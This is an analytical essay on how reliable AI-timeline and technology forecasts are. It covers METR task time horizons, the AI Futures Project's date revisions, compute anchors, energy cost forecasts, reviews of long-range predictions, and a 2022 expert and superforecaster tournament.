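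In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

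### The cost of a higher success rate

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR uses a 50% success rate because higher rates are hard to measure. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If design mistakes make two tasks in a hundred impossible, even a perfect system scores only 98%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to estimate these horizons. It assumes that a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The mathematics is the same as for the twenty-sided die, except that rolling the wrong number now means failure. A system with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

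The horizon for a success rate p is then ln(p) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The factor is 0.32 for an 80% success rate and about 1/69 for 99%. The table shows the results for a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns give the delay between the first system that can do tasks of a given length half the time and the first that can do them at the higher rate.

| Success rate | Longest task | Delay, 4-month doubling | Delay, 7-month doubling |
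|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI will be able to complete one-month tasks with 50% success in June 2027 and with 99% success in July 2029. Requiring a higher success rate delays the date by a fixed amount but doesn't change the doubling time. This fits the original data, in which the horizon doubled every 212 days at 50% success and every 213 days at 80%.

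Ord found that his curve fits the data about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He suggests that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any step means failing the task, and that current systems are bad at recovering from mistakes. People seem to recover better. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. But as with the Lindy effect, that could also happen if each person had a constant failure rate and some people were better than others.

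Tasks differ in the same way, which makes the table too optimistic. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same failure rate, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. When some tasks are much harder than others, the hard ones cause failures even at short lengths, so the horizon shrinks faster as the required success rate rises. Ord's factor for 80% is 0.32, but the measured factor was 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes against 59) and 0.18 for GPT-5 (25 minutes against 137). The true 99% horizon of a 16-hour system may well be shorter than 14 minutes.

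### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. They are also new to the people who attempt them, so a "two-hour task" is what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A forecaster whose threshold is a year of an experienced employee's work, or about 2,000 hours, should therefore set it at up to 20,000 hours on METR's scale. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, this moves the forecast date back by up to 13 months.

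Companies have begun to publish results from their own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses these results to estimate the task length at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time. Naam gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. These gaps are about five doublings, or 20 to 21 months at one doubling every four months.

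That delay assumes that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on tests, and Naam argues that it improves much more slowly. OpenAI's latest figures allow a rough check. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's systems' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under Ord's model, the failure rate fell by a factor of ln(0.23) / ln(0.46), or 1.9, on the shorter tasks and by almost the same factor on the longer ones. The horizon therefore nearly doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

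This is close to METR's long-run rate and about half as fast as its recent one. It may understate progress, since researchers could have handed over harder work as the systems improved. Success also varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Epoch AI found a similar gap between test scores and useful work when it tried six models on tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

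### Why the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has published enough of its reasoning for readers to see which part of a forecast changed. The table lists the median AGI dates given by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, from a record the project published in January 2026. They define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call top-expert-dominating AI.

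| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025, but for partly different reasons. Kokotajlo wrote in November that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, so he was reacting to what AI systems could do. Lifland changed his date in July, partly because of corrections to errors in the group's forecasting model and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down ("downlift"). He changed it again in November because of early results from a new model. Most of his four-year delay therefore doesn't reflect any slowdown in METR's trend.

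In 2026 Kokotajlo also lowered the task time horizon he required, from three years of work to one. That removes 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about six months at the four-month rate, or 11 months at the seven-month rate. He may have had good reasons for the change, but the date would have moved even if no AI system had improved. Readers who see only the new date can't tell whether he lowered the requirement or progress sped up.

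*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts the largest revision, which came in November 2026. Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now expected one in 2027, and they gave AI that outperforms top experts a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Kokotajlo announced that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all.

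The group said its biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate from Anthropic's own index of test results was 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

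If the task time horizon also grew twice as fast from now on, every remaining wait would halve, so AI would reach one-year tasks 14 months from the starting point instead of 28. For distant thresholds, the effect is larger if growth keeps accelerating because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings then take 21 months. However many doublings there are, the waits add up to at most 40 months (4 / 0.1), so AI would reach any threshold, even a million years of work, within that time. Under this assumption, if the one-year threshold is ten times too low, the true arrival date is about six months later than predicted, instead of 13.

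This makes the assumption very powerful, and the historical record gave it little support at first. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. In August 2025 a commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, started by tdo (2025), noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that in 2025. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the curve's date for that score on METR's tests was only a few months too early.

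Outsiders can't properly check the evidence behind the latest revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts, saying they could help competitors. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration could fade when spending growth slows. Even thezvi, who thinks the group has moved in the right direction, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

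### Brain-scale computing as the threshold

Earlier forecasters used the human brain to set the threshold. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

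Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. The fastest supercomputer passed 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in 2005, and by 2022 a graphics card for less than $2,000 came close to that speed. But nobody with a supercomputer in 2005 had human-level AI, so the stricter claim that a computer as powerful as the brain is enough by itself was wrong. Moravec's argument didn't require AI to arrive at once, because he had expected software to improve as researchers got access to faster machines.

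Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, changed the question from how much computation it takes to run a mind to how much it takes to train one. One of her anchors is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), that is 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Another is the computation in all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans, which she put at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. The second is 56 doublings above the first, which would take 28 years even if training compute kept doubling every six months. The choice of anchor therefore affects the arrival date far more than any dispute about the trend.

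Cotra spread her probability over these and several intermediate anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Around that time, AI companies passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a single training run without producing human-level AI. That counts against a literal reading of the childhood anchor, but she had given that anchor little weight. Her highest anchors remain untested because nobody has come anywhere near the amount of computing in them.

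The task time horizon is a better basis for a threshold than brain-scale computing, because it measures what AI systems can do rather than how much computing they use. But with both thresholds, forecasters have to assume, without a test, that a system that reaches the threshold will have the abilities they are predicting. METR can measure when a system completes a year-long programming task half the time, but forecasters have to assume that such a system could also run a research programme, which requires choosing which questions to pursue when no automatic score exists.

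## Experts and extrapolations compared with outcomes

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI until it arrives or the predicted dates pass. But researchers have scored forecasts of energy costs, military equipment and AI test results, and some compared experts' forecasts with simple extrapolations.

### Energy costs in 2019

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which specialists give a range of possible future costs and attach probabilities to it. The model forecasts came from four statistical methods that used either Moore's law or Wright's law. Each forecast started at most ten years before 2019.

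If forecasters judge their uncertainty well, the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles should contain the actual cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

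Counting how often a range contains the outcome favours wide ranges. The interval score corrects for this. For a 90% range, it adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and a lower score is better. Suppose an expert's 90% range for a cost is $50 to $70, a model's is $30 to $90, and the actual cost is $40. The expert scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220 and the model scores 60. If the cost had been $60, the expert would have scored 20 and the model 60. Comparing the medians with the outcome is a useful second check because widening a range doesn't move its median closer to the outcome.

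Six technologies is a small sample, though. If experts and models were equally good, the models would still do better in at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time. Energy costs also tend to move together, so the six comparisons were not independent. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models do better in general.

Both the experts and the models were too pessimistic, with median forecasts higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would also explain why costs fell faster than past trends suggested. The models did better partly because their wider ranges allowed more for unexpected changes. When the researchers made new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were still generally narrower than the models'.

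Wind experts made a similar mistake. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compares surveys from 2015 and 2020. Costs fell far more in those five years than the experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted. Those surveyed in 2020 expected costs to fall another 37% to 49% by 2050, or about 1.5% to 2.2% a year. Wind power would then be half as expensive as predicted in 2015.

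### Solar growth and geothermal costs

The best-known series of underestimates comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth was about 40%.

Later editions started from the higher solar capacity reached by then, but for years they projected roughly constant yearly installations. This means that exponential growth stops at once, though the projection may look cautious on a graph. If the world has 100 gigawatts and adds 40 every year, capacity grows by 40% in the first year, 29% in the second and 8% in the eleventh.

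The agency could reply that these projections were scenarios based on particular government policies, and that governments later did more than it had assumed. That would excuse one miss, but it is a weaker excuse for repeated misses in the same direction, since readers could have predicted that the next edition would raise its figures.

Experts may also worry about their reputations. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years (about 15% a year), even though solar costs have already fallen that fast. But he also said that prices could hit a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, became expensive. Solar growth must eventually slow, so a forecaster who predicts a slowdown every year will eventually be right.

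An early arrival doesn't always show that a forecast was wrong. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) asked 18 specialists about future solar module prices. The specialists' answers suggested that some type of module would very probably cost $1.20 per watt by 2030. The average module was already cheaper than that in 2013. This is consistent with the forecast, since 2013 falls before the 2030 deadline. To judge how surprised the specialists should have been, we would need the probability they gave for 2013.

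Projections for solar power and batteries are still often too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*, a recent collection of cost data. Way et al. (2022) argue that planners should update their energy models, because a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars.

Geothermal power, which uses underground heat, shows the opposite error. In 2024 the IEA used expert elicitation to project that its cost could fall by up to 80% by 2035. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) compiled a record of all 514 plants built over seventy years, 206 of them with cost data. They estimated that costs had risen by 20% with each doubling of capacity, with a 90% range from about 3% to 41%. Adjusting for exchange rates lowers the estimate to 14% and makes it less certain.

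Mueller and colleagues also interviewed 51 geothermal experts to find out why. Developers had used the best sites first, each site has different rock, and drilling crews can't easily pass on what they have learned. Newer drilling methods might make power cheaper, so the record of older plants doesn't rule out a fall in cost, but Mueller and colleagues think these methods are also unlikely to get cheaper as quickly as other renewables did. In this case, the experts interviewed about causes gave more useful information than those asked to predict a future cost.

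### Predictions for 2000 and 2020

Reviews of older forecasts mostly assess whether a predicted technology arrived, not what it cost. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 predictions from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for how far it had come true. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a complete system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

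Kott and Perconti compare this with earlier reviews. Albright (2002) assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 predictions from 1981 about mental health care. Fye and colleagues (2013) scored forecasts that gave a year for a particular event.

| Review | Forecast span | What counted as correct | Share correct |
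|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Judged correct for 2000 | About 80% in computers and communications, below 50% in other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | Event happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | Technology available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Event close to the predicted year | 38% to 39% |
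| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Event close to the predicted year | 14% |

The gap between 76% and 14% comes at least partly from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues accepted an error of up to 30% of the forecast span in either direction. Under that rule, a 1995 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2020 would be correct if it arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If the technology arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as correct and Fye and colleagues would score it as wrong. If it arrived in 2024, the scores would be reversed.

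The 76% offers some reassurance about forecasts of whether a technology will exist by a certain year, but the 14% is more relevant to predicting when it will arrive. The 14% is especially discouraging because the rule allows a larger error for longer forecasts, six years for a 20-year forecast compared with a year and a half for a five-year one.

Accuracy also depended on the field. In Kott and Perconti's study, it averaged 0.87 for sensing, communications and other information technologies, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. A difference this large would occur by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on where they drew the line between correct and incorrect predictions. Albright found a similar result and attributed it to the steady trends in cost and performance that computers and communications already had in 1967. If so, the forecasters may have succeeded by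 extending these trends rather than by judging each invention separately.

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. This supports extrapolation, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Forecasters can use quantitative methods only for technologies with recorded measurements, and those may be the easiest to predict.

Japan has one of the longest records of organised expert forecasts. Government researchers there have asked large numbers of specialists about every five years since 1971 when hundreds of technologies will be realised. They use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. In later checks, roughly two-thirds of the early topics were judged at least partly realised, but far fewer were judged fully realised. These rates are also weak evidence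 about timing unless the checkers compare the year of arrival with the predicted year.

Relying on the most knowledgeable members of a Delphi panel may not make forecasts more accurate. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasts, cites an analysis of a 1993 German survey and a 1998 Austrian one. In both, the people who rated their own knowledge highest tended to be more optimistic than those who rated it somewhat lower. The early arrival dates predicted by AGI researchers fit this pattern, although optimism alone doesn't show who was more accurate.

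### How good are the reviews?

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large numbers of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He reports in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that he found few and that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Even precise forecasts can be hard to classify. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was about five years too early. It fails under a strict deadline but passes easily under the 30% rule because it was made 28 years ahead.

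Muehlhauser also found that most forecasters hadn't stated how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time did well if she gave each a 50% chance, but badly if she gave each 90%. Kott and Perconti made this problem worse by turning conditional predictions like "possible, if research makes enough progress" into plain claims that the technology would be available.

Most reviews don't compare the predictions with a baseline, so readers can't tell how hard they were. One of the 81 military predictions, from a book published in 2000, was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks targets for guided weapons. The US Air Force had already fitted one to a Predator drone in 1999. Two other predictions contradicted each other on whether electromagnetic guns would be available, so one was almost certain to be right and the other wrong. The mental health predictions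 can be compared with chance, because each was that something would or wouldn't happen. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 of the 18 right about 5% of the time.

The predictions that survive may also be unusually accurate. In 2014, journalists praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions, but people rarely republish old predictions that were dull and wrong. Kott and Perconti reduced this problem by searching for several works instead of starting with a famous success. However, they excluded statements too vague to judge and didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

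Forecasts of events more than 20 years ahead are so rare that Fye and colleagues left them out as outliers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected precise political and economic forecasts up to 25 years ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates. The evidence on 30-year technology forecasts therefore consists of a few small studies, and most of it doesn't test whether the predicted year was right.

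### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A more recent study avoids several of these problems. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for 172 precisely worded questions about AI, climate technology, weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 whose answers became known.

Four of them concerned AI: scores on three sets of test questions and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters had given to the actual outcomes.

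| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For the gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

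The experts were less wrong on all four questions. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on language models improving quickly over the same three years, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

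Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The medians of many forecasts were considerably more accurate, and there was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. This is a strong result for such a simple method. However, many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result is weaker evidence about questions where a trend breaks.

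The institute's later panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has more AI specialists. Its members include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. Their median forecast for when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks was 2030. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours. If task length keeps doubling at METR's long-run rate, AI will reach eight hours around the end of 2026. The panel's date will be several years too late unless progress slows sharply or the panel's tasks turn out to be much harder than METR's.

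### From test scores to arrival dates

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, cites the 2.3% forecast as evidence that AI progress keeps surprising experts. It adds that the Metaculus date for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Forecasters did expect too little in these cases, but these cases don't show how far anyone should move a forecast of human-level AI.

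Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster expected AI to achieve a certain test result in 2031 and reach human level in 2060. AI achieves the test result in 2025, after three years instead of nine. If she overestimated the time for all AI progress by the same factor, the 38 years she expected before human-level AI become about 13, and her date moves to around 2035. If she misjudged only that kind of test, and a different ability is the last to arrive, her date should stay at 2060.

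The 2022 tournament's question about "advanced AI" set four conditions, which are listed in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn a particular Atari game from 100 hours of play. The arrival date is when a single system first meets all four conditions. Faster progress in answering questions brings that date forward only if question answering was the last unmet condition, or if the same improvements help with the others.

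Test scores can also rise faster than general ability. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that test questions have turned up in training data. An olympiad medal is less likely to reflect questions seen in training because the problems are new each year, but it measures only one kind of mathematics.

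The experts who were less surprised by the test results predicted an earlier date for advanced AI than the superforecasters, with a median of 2046 compared with 2060. But only nine AI experts answered that question. The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. It didn't test for a correlation with predicted arrival dates, so participants who foresaw fast progress could still have predicted those dates more accurately.

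Forecasters also gave inconsistent answers about the distant future. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey shortly afterwards, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much, which may be a higher bar than Bostrom would use. Even so, the discrepancy makes their exact dates hard to trust.

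The tournament's next test is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

The forecasters underestimated the benchmark results, which is a good reason to expect earlier dates than they gave in 2022 and to use a wider range, but not to move every date by the same proportion.

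### Which source to use, and how to combine them

*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* finds that people tend to do better than models when data are sparse, but that models can use far more data than people. Together with the scored forecasts, this suggests that whether to start from human judgement or a model should depend on the amount of data available.

| Question | Better starting point |
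|---|---|
| Cost or performance within about ten years, with a long and steady record | Trend extrapolation with an error range |
| Whether a trend's causes will last | Engineers and others who know those causes |
| Whether a precisely defined event will happen within a few years | Median of many forecasters, checked against a simple trend |
| When a technology with no comparable record will first work | Experts, with a very wide range |

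The option in the last row is there only for lack of a better one. Few studies have tested experts on such questions, and the reviews give little reason to trust the exact years they predict.

Forecasters can combine expert judgment with extrapolation by asking experts about the parts of a model instead of the final date. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on an online forum, recommends this approach partly because experts on emerging technologies disagree about causes as well as probabilities. Mueller and colleagues use a similar method for new geothermal technologies, which have no long cost record. Experts rate characteristics such as how complex a plant is and how much its design must be customized for each site. Technologies that rate highly on these have tended to get cheaper slowly, so the ratings help to estimate a learning rate before there is enough cost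 data to measure one.

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, suggest that engineers exchange judgements over several rounds with experts on public policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. For experts who missed the 2019 energy costs, wider ranges are a change in the right direction, but only later outcomes can show whether they are wide enough.

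A forecaster can also average an expert's estimate with a trend, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances. Suppose a trend gives a cost of $40 with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log cost, and an expert predicts $60 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expert gets 80% of the weight, and averaging the log costs gives a combined forecast of about $55.

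But if the expert's past ranges have been half as wide as they should have been, her standard deviation should be 0.6. The two forecasts then get equal weight, and the combined forecast falls to $49. If the expert looked at the same trend before giving her estimate, the two errors are not independent, and the combined forecast is less certain than the formula implies.
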